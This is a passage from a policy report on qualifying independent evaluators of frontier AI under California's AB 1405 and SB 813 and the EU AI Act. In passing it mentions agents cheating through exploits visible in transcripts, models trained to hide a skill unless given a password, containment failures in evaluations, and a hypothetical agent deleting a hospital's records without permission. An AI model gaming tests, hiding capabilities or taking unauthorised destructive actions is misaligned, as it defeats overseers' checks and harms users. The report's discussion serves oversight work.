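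**Surveillance visits.** An accreditation body has to reassess a laboratory at least every two years, and many visit every year. The assessors would watch staff read transcripts, then trace a finished report back to the logs. Between visits, the agents, the harness and the evaluator's own monitoring software may change every month. The evaluator has to check each change and revalidate the method if the change could affect the results. If this takes two people one week each month, it uses about 6.5% of the staff's working time. Five methods that each need this much work would use about a third.

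The first service could pass. The second would run into trouble at almost every step:

| Step | Finding cheating in transcripts | Testing for help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Staff can define an exploit and give examples | Nobody has agreed how much help is too much |
| Validation | Planted exploits provide known answers | No model exists whose real ability to help is known, and nobody can ethically let novices finish the task |
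| Uncertainty | Error rates and chance account for much of it | The largest source may be poor elicitation, which is very hard to put a number on |
| Comparison | Teams can swap transcripts | Few teams may handle the material, and they may use different tasks |
| Surveillance | Staff can revalidate on new agents | Developers may have replaced the model several times before the next visit |

The most serious problem is that AI evaluators have no known answers to check their results against. A chemist can check an instrument by measuring a reference material, such as a sample with a certified amount of lead. An AI evaluator could test the same copy of an open model every month, and if its score jumped from 40% to 55%, something in the method would have changed. But a steady 40% would show only that the method was consistent, since the model might be capable of 70% with better elicitation.

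Researchers have partly worked around this by training models to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. An evaluator can then measure how much of the hidden skill its method recovers without the password. This is a useful check on elicitation, but as with other planted test material, the hidden skill may not resemble a real case.

### Accredit now, or wait?

The best reason to start accrediting evaluators now is that accreditation catches ordinary mistakes. For example, routine validation on a model with known scores could have exposed the problems behind Singapore's low first maths score in the government institutes' 2024 pilot. Accreditation would also let someone other than the developer decide whether an evaluator is fit for a job, and would give outsiders somewhere to complain. NATA's *Building Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that accreditation can verify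 the competence of organisations that assess AI systems. As Australia's accreditation body, NATA would gain work, but its argument holds for tests with clear right answers.

A2LA, an American accreditation body, already has a programme for laboratories that test for threat agents, so dangerous subject matter is also no reason to delay accreditation.

The main argument for waiting is that the methods are immature. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) points out that applying a method properly does not make it valid. Accreditation could also keep a weak method in use. After spending months validating a test, the eight-person evaluator would have a reason to keep using it when a better one appeared. Clients might also prefer the older test because it came with an accreditation mark.

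Standards bodies work too slowly to solve this by themselves. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in late 2023, but the rules for its certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, weren't published until July 2025, and companies were buying certificates in the meantime. A European standard on the accuracy and robustness of AI was still a draft in January 2026, according to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026). A standard that prescribed particular tests for frontier models would probably be out of date by the time it was published.

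Accreditation could also favour large firms, which already have staff to write procedures and prepare for assessors. EY, one of the four biggest accounting networks, did the work behind Copilot's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certifier's insurance or other cover to be in proportion to the client's revenue, a rule that would be especially hard on small organisations if lawmakers copied it for model evaluators. A small certifier would need far more cover to audit OpenAI than to audit a start-up, even if both jobs took the same time. ISO/IEC 17025 has no such rule, which is another reason to prefer it for model tests.

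These objections are strong against accrediting evaluators to make broad judgments about a model's safety, but much weaker against accrediting them to run narrow tests, particularly if they may improve their methods without asking permission each time.

### Flexible scope

Under a fixed scope, a laboratory is accredited for named methods and has to apply before it adds or changes one. Many accreditation bodies already offer a flexible scope as an alternative, in which they approve a kind of test and the limits within which the laboratory may change its methods. The laboratory validates each change itself and keeps an up-to-date list of the methods it uses, and the assessors later examine how it made those decisions.

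With a flexible scope for detecting exploits in agents' transcripts, the eight-person evaluator could replace its monitoring software or start checking for a new type of exploit without waiting for an assessment visit, but it could not add the biological test. It would have to validate a new method before using it on a client's model and identify in its report which version of the method it used.

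The risk is that the evaluator checks its own work for a year or more before anyone else does. An accreditation body could reduce that risk by granting a fixed scope first and making it flexible only after the evaluator had validated a few changes well. At each visit, the assessors could choose some of the changes and ask the evaluator's staff to repeat the validation. The evaluator could also send its list of changes to the accreditation body every month, so that a sudden run of them would prompt an early visit.

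Even with a flexible scope, doing and recording the validation is still a burden for small evaluators. Governments could help by producing shared test material, such as a secret set of labelled transcripts and open models with planted behaviours. Evaluators would then not each have to build their own, and assessors would have a common basis for comparing applicants. The material would need regular replacement as new agents found new ways to cheat.

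*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes separating criteria that evaluators can already verify from those that still lack reliable measurements. The same division would work for accreditation. The eight-person evaluator could report its cheating figure as an accredited result and its biological findings separately, marked as outside the accreditation. A government might still give the biological findings more weight because the harm would be much greater, but it would know that they rested on the biologists' judgement.

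## Registration, designation and licensing in the United States

The eight-person evaluator would not need accreditation to work in California. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, and neither requires accreditation. AB 1405 creates a register that auditors must join before they do a certain kind of audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary status, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which is harder to get than a place on the register because auditors must show the state they can assess the risks of AI.

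In November a state agency recommended turning IVO status into a licence, which would require new legislation. Illinois and Congress have their own measures.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 | What comes next |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 (California) | Law | Register due by 1 December 2027, registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| SB 813 (California) | Law | Criteria for IVOs due by 1 May 2027 |
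| November recommendations (California) | No legal force | Lawmakers can introduce bills from 7 December 2026 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Law | Independent audits compulsory from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (Congress) | Bill | A supporter has called for a committee vote |

The two 2027 dates come from the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom signed on 18 September to speed up both laws. SB 813 had given the state until January 2028, and AB 1405 until January 2029. The order sets 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for the register, though a law firm's summary on Mondaq gives both dates for the register. The order does not change the date of compulsory registration, so auditors should have 13 months to join. Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, could relax the order's deadlines, but only the legislature could change the dates in the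 laws.

### What an auditor has to file

Under California's AB 1405, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. An audit is covered if it assesses internal controls, processes or systems necessary for compliance with state law, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A check on whether a developer follows its framework would therefore probably be a covered audit, but a test of whether its model can write attack code probably would not be, unless it formed part of such a check. Much of METR's and Apollo Research's model testing may therefore not require registration.

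Registering is mostly paperwork. The auditor gives its name and contact details, the California laws under which it audits, any certifications or accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It also files a standard operating procedure, from which it may remove trade secrets. In the procedure, the auditor must refer to any standards it applies and explain the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods.

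Registration requires no exam or minimum experience. Under the rule on claims, the eight-person evaluator would have to describe its validation if it claimed a detection rate, but a competitor that had never checked its method could make no claim about accuracy and have nothing to explain. A careful client would notice the difference, but the agency would register both. The agency must also publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

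### The duties that follow

AB 1405 sets stricter requirements for the audit itself. The auditor must assign people who collectively have the knowledge and skills the audit needs, including any specialised expertise. It must also follow widely recognised industry standards where appropriate ones exist. ISO/IEC 42001 could be one for auditing a company's AI procedures, but there may be none for reading agents' transcripts, in which case this duty would require little of the auditor.

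The auditor's report must include:

- the scope and objectives of the audit
- the results and the documentation needed to show their basis
- suitable measures to fix each deficiency
- whether the company followed its own safety standards, where these are within the scope
- the audit's limits, including any material gaps in evidence or access
- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the law

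AB 1405's rule on gaps is valuable because an auditor could not accept a developer's refusal to provide logs and then report a clean result without disclosing the refusal. But the report goes to the audited company, and the bill does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so the people who most need to know about the gaps may never see it.

AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the report and the evidence behind it for at least ten years. This helps anyone who later investigates a bad audit, but some of the evidence may be transcripts that contain a working attack, which are often safest to delete once the work is over. A small auditor therefore has to guard dangerous material for longer, and the bill sets no security requirements for storing it.

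The agency may investigate when it receives a report that an auditor has broken the law. If it finds a violation, it may remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. AB 1405 does not set fines or provide for routine inspections.

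Enforcement therefore depends heavily on complaints, but developers have reason to complain about harsh audits and not lenient ones. The public usually cannot judge an audit because it has not seen the report. Complaints about leniency are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff. AB 1405 protects them from retaliation for reporting violations and bars their employer from using their contracts to prevent them from doing so.

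Accounting firms have to register, but the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence, competence and report contents if they comply with California's accountancy law and the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. When the agency finds that a firm in good standing has broken the law, the state's Board of Accountancy investigates. Relying on the accounting profession's rules and regulator is reasonable for conflicts of interest, which those rules already cover in detail, but less reassuring for competence. The accountants' code requires competence too, but a board used to judging financial audits may struggle to tell whether a team knew how to find exploits in an agent's transcripts.

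### Whom the 12-month rule covers

Accounts of AB 1405 differ on whether its 12-month rule covers auditors who previously worked for the audited company, auditors who later join it, or both. The bill's history probably explains the confusion. An early version barred auditors from accepting a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. A later version also barred them from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted law omits the first ban and narrows the second.

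An auditor may not assign someone to an audit if they worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for, or a material part in, the subject of the audit. No one may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company while conducting the audit.

| Person | Does AB 1405 allow it? |
|---|---|
| She built the developer's monitoring system, left eight months ago and would now audit that system | No |
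| She worked in the developer's sales team until last month and would audit the same system | Yes, unless another tie impairs her independence |
| She built the monitoring system but left 13 months ago | Not barred by the 12-month rule, though the ban on auditing one's own work might still apply |
| She discusses a job with the developer during the audit | No |
| She starts discussing a job the day after her part in the audit ends | Yes |

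The third case is uncertain because the ban on self-review covers systems that "the auditor" designed or operated for the company. The auditor is usually a firm, and it is unclear whether the ban also covers a system that one of the firm's employees built in her last job. The general ban on financial interests raises the same question. It covers shares that the firm owns, but may not cover the $2 million of shares that one of its testers owns. The agency can adopt further independence standards, and it should settle both points before registration becomes compulsory.

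Dropping the ban on later employment weakens the law, since an auditor can hope for a job offer without asking for one. But the ban would have made recruitment harder. An engineer who helped audit all the leading developers would have been barred from working for each of them for a year, and many good engineers would not accept that. The rule on job talks prevents the clearest conflicts with much less harm to recruitment.

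### Applying to become an IVO

An IVO is an auditor that the state has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system and in identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires an applicant to submit:

- its qualifications
- information that addresses the state's criteria
- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use
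- documents that allow the agency to verify the application

The agency still has to write the criteria. At a minimum, it must consider whether the applicant can assess risks, has staff or contractors with sufficient technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge that company reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but an IVO may still worry that an unfavorable result will lose it the next contract.

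SB 813 requires the agency to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend or terminate a designation, but it does not include security among the minimum criteria for granting one. An evaluator could therefore lose its designation over a weakness that nobody had looked for when it applied. After the Irregular incidents, the agency has good reason to add containment and security to the criteria for designation, and SB 813 allows it to do so.

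SB 813 also does not limit a designation to the methods that the applicant lists. The eight-person evaluator might earn its designation with its work on cheating and then describe itself as an IVO when it reports on biological weapons. A designation has no expiry date either. An IVO reports each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and any changes to its application. The agency could use these reports to spot an evaluator whose skills had fallen behind, but only if the criteria required evidence of current skill.

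The agency must judge applicants "with respect to an AI system or model in operation", which could also cause trouble for frontier evaluators. If the agency took "in operation" to mean already in public use, the criteria would not cover the tests that developers commission before release, which are most of what these evaluators do.

The agency must consult widely and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, and competition may make their companies less likely to agree on a weak rule, though all of them might benefit from easy criteria. The agency must report the groups' findings to the legislature, and it could reduce suspicion by showing which proposals came from the companies.

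The law appropriates no money and provides for no application fee. Building a secret set of planted exploits costs much more than judging an applicant's CVs, so without further funds the agency may have to rely mostly on documents.

### The legal value of an audit

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO or have an audit, and it does not reserve any work for IVOs. Its main incentive for an audit is that it could help the developer in a lawsuit. For example, if an AI agent deleted a hospital's records and the hospital sued, the fact that the developer had been audited in accordance with a standard identified under SB 813 would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

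The law firm on Mondaq finds the phrase unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The hospital might be able to use the audit too. If the auditor had warned that the agent could delete files without permission, and the developer released it anyway, the report would be good evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Some developers' lawyers may therefore recommend a narrow audit, or none.

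The clause covers the fact that an audit took place, regardless of whether it went well or whether an IVO did it, so a developer could get the same legal benefit from an ordinary registered auditor. For now, an evaluator that becomes an IVO gains mainly a state title. The title may be worth having if clients respect it, and it would become much more valuable if California made IVO audits compulsory.

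### The licence proposed in November 2026

Newsom's September order asked the Government Operations Agency to study, among other questions, whether large developers should have to accept independent verification organizations (IVOs) on their premises, and whether IVOs should verify the developers' safety frameworks, risk assessments and emergency shutdown switches.

The agency's answer, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November. Four outside experts advised on it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the proposals. The state would set baseline standards for developers, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. This would remove the doubt about models "in operation".

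IVOs would need a licence to do this work. The state could revoke it if an IVO lacked sufficient independence or technical expertise, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that IVOs would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess developers continuously, have sufficient access to models and give regulators unredacted findings.

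The recommendations need the legislature's approval to become law, and California cannot yet order the emergency shutdowns that attracted most of the attention.

Sending unredacted findings to regulators would have solved part of the problem with METR's November report on Anthropic, because a regulator could have read the analysis that Anthropic kept from the public. But the state would then hold trade secrets and descriptions of attacks from every large developer, so it would have to meet security requirements at least as strict as those for evaluators.

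The power to revoke a licence is useful only if the state can do without the evaluator that holds it. If only two organisations in the country can test whether a model helps people build biological weapons, revoking one licence would leave developers with a single choice, and revoking both would stop the tests, so officials might tolerate poor work. The decision would be easier if each licence listed the types of test it covered, because officials could withdraw permission for one type and leave the rest in place.

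The agency also suggests that officials consider assigning evaluators to developers. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October about the "soft pressure" on evaluators to stay on good terms with the laboratories. Assignment would probably reduce that pressure, as the combined measures in Gujarat suggest. To make assignments, the state would need to know which tests each evaluator does well, which is another reason to give each licence a scope.

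Another proposal would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. A 5% surcharge on a $2 million contract would raise $100,000. The surcharge would affect only evaluators that charge fees, and the clients who pay them. METR charges developers no fees, so its work would raise nothing. The money would not pay for evaluations or for supervising evaluators. A levy on large developers, whether or not they paid for an audit, would not put paid evaluations at a disadvantage.

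The first reactions came largely from supporters of more auditing. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026), based on a release from the governor's office, quotes Freedman of Fathom calling the document a detailed roadmap for putting independent oversight into practice. AVERI, a non-profit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers. Anthropic said it was encouraged that discussion of independent evaluation was moving forward.

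Becerra promised to act quickly with the legislature. In a written statement quoted by Jefferson Public Radio, he singled out incident reporting and the power to shut down models, so licences for evaluators may not come first.

### Illinois and Congress

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, a year before California's registration becomes compulsory. This should give evaluators steadier work than California's optional system, but it also makes the choice of auditor more important, because a developer that has to buy an audit may look for an undemanding one.

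An audit for Illinois would probably not be a "covered AI audit" in California, because AB 1405 appears to concern compliance with California's own laws. But a developer might want one audit to serve both states, and its auditor would then have to register in California from 2029. Under SB 813, the agency must, where practicable, accept reports and audits prepared for substantially similar requirements, as long as they also meet California's requirements.

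The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supports the bill, and that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, had called in September for a committee vote.

In June, the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte had also circulated a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It has a section on audits and assessments by independent verification organisations (IVOs), the name California also uses. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article by someone at Fathom, supports the plan and credits the IVO model to its author and colleagues. If Congress adopted the name with different criteria, an evaluator could be an IVO under California law but not under federal law, and few readers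 of its reports would know which law the name referred to.

### The criteria that remain undefined

| | Registered auditor (AB 1405) | IVO (SB 813) | Licensed IVO (November proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must qualify | Anyone who does a covered audit from 2029 | Nobody, since the status is voluntary | Organisations that do the compulsory evaluations |
| Skills test | None, though the team must collectively have the skills | Review of qualifications and methods | Sufficient technical expertise |
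| Conflict rules | No interest likely to impair independence, no job talks during the audit, and a 12-month rule for some staff | Conflicts managed, no control by the assessed company, and no payment by result | Sufficient independence, and perhaps assignment by the state |
| Security rules | None stated | Lapses count towards suspension | For lawmakers to decide |
| Loss of status | Removal, after notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem | Suspension or termination, under procedures due by May 2027 | Revocation |

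Most of the important words in this table have no agreed meaning. For example, under SB 813 the agency could decide that an applicant has "sufficient technical expertise" to test for biological risks if it employs two people with doctorates in biology. It could instead require the applicant to recover most of a skill that a model has been trained to hide. A consultancy with well-qualified staff might meet the first requirement and fail the second.

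"Sufficient access" is just as open to interpretation. It could mean a week with the released product or six months with the same access as an employee. The definition affects an evaluator's qualification as well as the result of the evaluation, because an evaluator can fairly lose its licence for missing a flaw only if it had the access needed to find it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains why lawmakers might leave such terms open. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The report concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

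Several contributors to the report have since changed jobs, which shows how small this field is. Tino Cuéllar, one of the writers, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and gave the company's response to the November recommendations. Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has moved to OpenAI. Another of the writers now works for the California Office of Emergency Services, which the agency consulted on those recommendations. A registry of evaluators could usefully record moves like these, though they don't make the report wrong.

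The argument for flexibility is good, but it does not justify leaving "sufficient" undefined after May 2027. Because SB 813 requires the agency to review its criteria regularly, the agency can publish a specific test now and replace it when a better one appears. Under a vague criterion, officials would still decide who qualified, and rejected applicants would find it harder to show that the decision was unfair.

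### Objections and the sponsors' replies

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes in a company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, worries more about tests that companies run for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. When Newsom signed the laws, she said that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

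Both could be right, depending on what the law measures. A rule that depends only on whether an audit took place encourages minimal audits, and the clause on lawsuits in SB 813 is close to such a rule. An earlier version of the bill would have partly addressed this by having a new commission set both a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Developers could then have shown that they did more than the minimum. The enacted law has no commission and no second standard, though the agency could still identify a demanding standard alongside a basic one.

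Publishing results would also help. Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists says evaluators should share their work so that others can judge its quality. A developer could still buy a minimal audit, but other evaluators could point out that it was minimal.

Small evaluators have reason to worry about the cost of registration. AB 1405 limits fees to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If that were $1 million a year and every auditor paid the same, the fee would be $2,000 with 500 auditors but $20,000 with 50, a serious expense for an eight-person group. Ten years of secure storage and a written operating procedure would also take a larger share of a small group's income, while accounting firms can rely on professional rules they already follow.

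The laws offer smaller groups some help. SB 813's definition of an auditor expressly includes academic institutions and non-profits, and its rule on reusing earlier work should spare them some duplicate paperwork. The agency could also set lower fees for them. A compulsory licence would threaten smaller groups more than either existing law does, because any group that could not afford one would lose the right to do the work.

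The November recommendations also cover only catastrophic risk, leaving out discrimination, lost jobs and harm to children's mental health. The co-authors argue that a system of credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to evaluate other harms later. The administrative parts of the system, such as the register and the complaints process, may be reusable, but the auditors are less likely to be, because each kind of harm needs its own experts.

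Some critics of SB 813 also doubted its sponsor, Fathom, an outside group that promoted the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2025 version described Fathom as having "hopes of becoming" one of the bodies the bill would empower to certify AI. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which often disagree about lawsuits, both opposed that version. Fathom's interest does not make its proposal bad, but Fathom should have no part in writing the criteria for any designation or licence it applies for.

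Companies that operate nationally are mainly concerned about fragmentation. If ten states each ran their own register, an evaluator might pay ten fees and follow ten definitions of a conflict of interest to deliver one report on one model. Big consultancies could manage this more easily than non-profits, so fragmentation would also reduce the number of evaluators. O'Shaughnessy adds that an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has a domestic one.

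The laws' supporters do not claim that state rules are ideal. Newsom called for national regulation when he signed them, and Bauer-Kahan argues that rules in one jurisdiction prepare the way for rules in another. SB 813 also requires the agency to align its criteria with existing professional and regulatory standards where practicable. These replies are persuasive while Congress has passed nothing and few states have acted, but they would weaken if other states adopted the IVO model with incompatible qualifying tests. California could reduce that risk by publishing its test material and accepting another state's decision when the applicant had passed the same test, so that evaluators would have to prove each skill only once.

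## Qualification rules for evaluators under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is a single law for all 27 member states, so evaluators do not face a different register in each country. But it gives outside evaluators three routes to assessing AI, each with its own qualification rules.

| Route | What the outsider assesses | Who chooses the outsider | Whom the outsider must be independent of |
|---|---|---|---|
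| Code of Practice | A general-purpose model with systemic risk | The developer | That developer |
| Article 92 | A general-purpose model that the EU wants to investigate | The European Commission, the EU's executive | Every AI provider |
| Notified body | Certain high-risk systems, such as some that identify people by their faces | Usually the provider, from the bodies that member states have designated | The provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system |

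The Act's nearest equivalent to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

### Evaluators chosen by the developer

The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a voluntary code describes one way to do so. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which did not sign any of the code, still has to comply with the Act but has not promised to use outside evaluators.

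That promise is in the chapter drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Signatories agree to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to their own testing. To be adequately qualified, an evaluator must:

- have significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models
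- have appropriate information-security protocols
- agree to protect commercial secrets, if it needs to see any

The chapter also gives examples of expertise in an evaluation team, which are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that has passed peer review or is widely used, and three years of work in a relevant field. These are more specific than the Frontier Model Forum's "deep" or "strong" skills. A biologist could have three years of relevant work without having tested a model, but the separate requirement for evaluation experience should prevent a team of such biologists from qualifying.

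The experience requirement makes it hard for a new group to get its first job. The chapter partly eases this problem by requiring signatories to also give some independent evaluators free access after a model's release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. Each signatory publishes its own criteria for choosing these evaluators and could reserve some places for newcomers. Signatories normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

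An "independent external" evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its subsidiaries and associates. It must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, protected by contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies. The definition sets no threshold for how much income from one developer counts as dependence. It also covers only ties to the developer whose model is being evaluated, so a company that depends on a rival developer could meet it.

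Neither the qualification criteria nor the definition says anything about containment, which failed in Irregular's tests.

### If the developer finds nobody

A signatory does not need outside evaluators in two cases. In the first, the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already counts as a safe reference. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. A developer's most capable new model should therefore rarely qualify.

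In the second case, the developer searches early but cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The chapter's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer may then go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The chapter does not say how large that allowance should be. For example, a developer might set its limit at a score of 50% on a biological test, and its own staff might measure 42%. The model passes at 47% if the developer adds five points for the missing outside check, but fails at 52% if it adds ten. Because the developer chooses the allowance, failing to find an outside evaluator may have little consequence for it.

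A developer could also make its search fail by offering poor terms. The chapter limits this by requiring adequate access, computing power and time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, much longer than the 10 to 14 days' notice that Kasten described to NPR. A developer that offered three days and found no takers would struggle to show that it had searched properly. The developer must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, whether outside evaluators influenced its decision to proceed. If it used no outside evaluators, the AI Office can ask why.

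### Scoring the evaluators

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on qualification and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop in July 2026 and published a report on the workshop in October, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office says its views may still change.

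A scoring system could define what counts as dependence. However, if the AI Office added the scores together, a brilliant team that got most of its income from the developer could outscore a competent team with no such tie. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent that.

The AI Office chose participants partly for their experience of evaluating models or their influential writing on the subject. They knew the work well, but some may benefit from criteria that favour established evaluators. The AI Office could reduce this risk by trying the scores on a few new groups before adopting them.

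The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) said the workshop would not cover the requirements for experts whom the Commission appoints. A high score would therefore not qualify an evaluator for such an appointment.

### Experts appointed by the Commission

Article 92 of the Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the information it has requested from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, they must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel, a group of experts who advise the AI Office. They need particular expertise in AI, independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

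The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains how to judge independence. The Commission must take into account:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources
- earlier appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission
- contracts with the provider under test, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months

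These are factors to weigh, and none automatically rules an expert out. Experts also have to declare their interests and stay independent throughout the appointment. Before appointing them, the Commission has to assess whether they have security protocols or access to someone else's. Allowing shared access would help a small non-profit that could borrow a secure facility.

The rule on contracts could exclude some of the best candidates, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. An evaluator that does the work the Code asks for will usually sign an access agreement with the developer, and that agreement then counts against the evaluator under Article 92. The Commission should give little weight to past agreements that involved no payment and left the evaluator in control of its conclusions. Otherwise, it may have to choose mainly among people who have never worked closely with a frontier model.

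A provider may object to an expert, but its objection can end the appointment only if the provider clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or who fails to protect confidential information. An evaluator with critical views is therefore better protected from exclusion under these rules than under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, which lets OpenAI approve the staff.

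The access can also be much better. The Commission can demand model weights, source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can require the provider to switch off logging of the test, so that the provider cannot learn the questions. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, supported the access powers in its comments on the draft regulation but recommended seven changes to the text.

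### The scientific panel

The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel as Article 92 experts without a further selection procedure. It can also choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or by public tender.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 people, who serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. While serving, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The regulation does not expressly ban members from owning shares in AI providers or set a cooling-off period for former employees, so the treatment of such ties depends largely on how strictly officials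 read the declarations.

It also requires at least four-fifths of the panel's members to be nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. On a full panel of 60, that leaves at most 12 places for everyone else, including Americans and Britons, who run many of the best-known evaluators. Each of the 30 countries should have between one and three members if it has suitable applicants. These quotas make sense for a body that advises on EU law, but they are a poor way to find the few people who can test a model for a particular danger. The selection rules for Article 92 experts in Regulation 2026/1755 set no such quotas, so the Commission can look beyond the panel.

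The panel can also prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk. This takes a simple majority, which is 31 votes on a full panel. If a member becomes an Article 92 expert, the Commission must check whether that job conflicts with the member's current work for the panel and, if so, reassign the panel work.

### What has happened since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the Commission had by then filled all 60 places on the panel and appointed the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as Lead Scientific Adviser, and the panel had held its first meeting. The regulation on Article 92 experts took effect on 10 August.

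On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. One set asked about safety, security and independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the models under Article 92. The requests could show whether developers are using the Code's exceptions too freely.

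The AI Office may need outside help to follow up. Its evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same team. They had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the rules on systemic risk. If there were 15 providers with one model each, the 36 staff would have to do 60 assessments to check every model for the four risks that the Code specifies.

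In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety. Five of the six lots covered types of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth was for software to test agents. The Commission would still have to appoint a contractor and assess its independence before the contractor could serve as an Article 92 expert.

### Notified bodies and high-risk systems

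A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to check products against EU law. Under the AI Act, notified bodies assess certain high-risk systems and must meet the requirements in Article 31.

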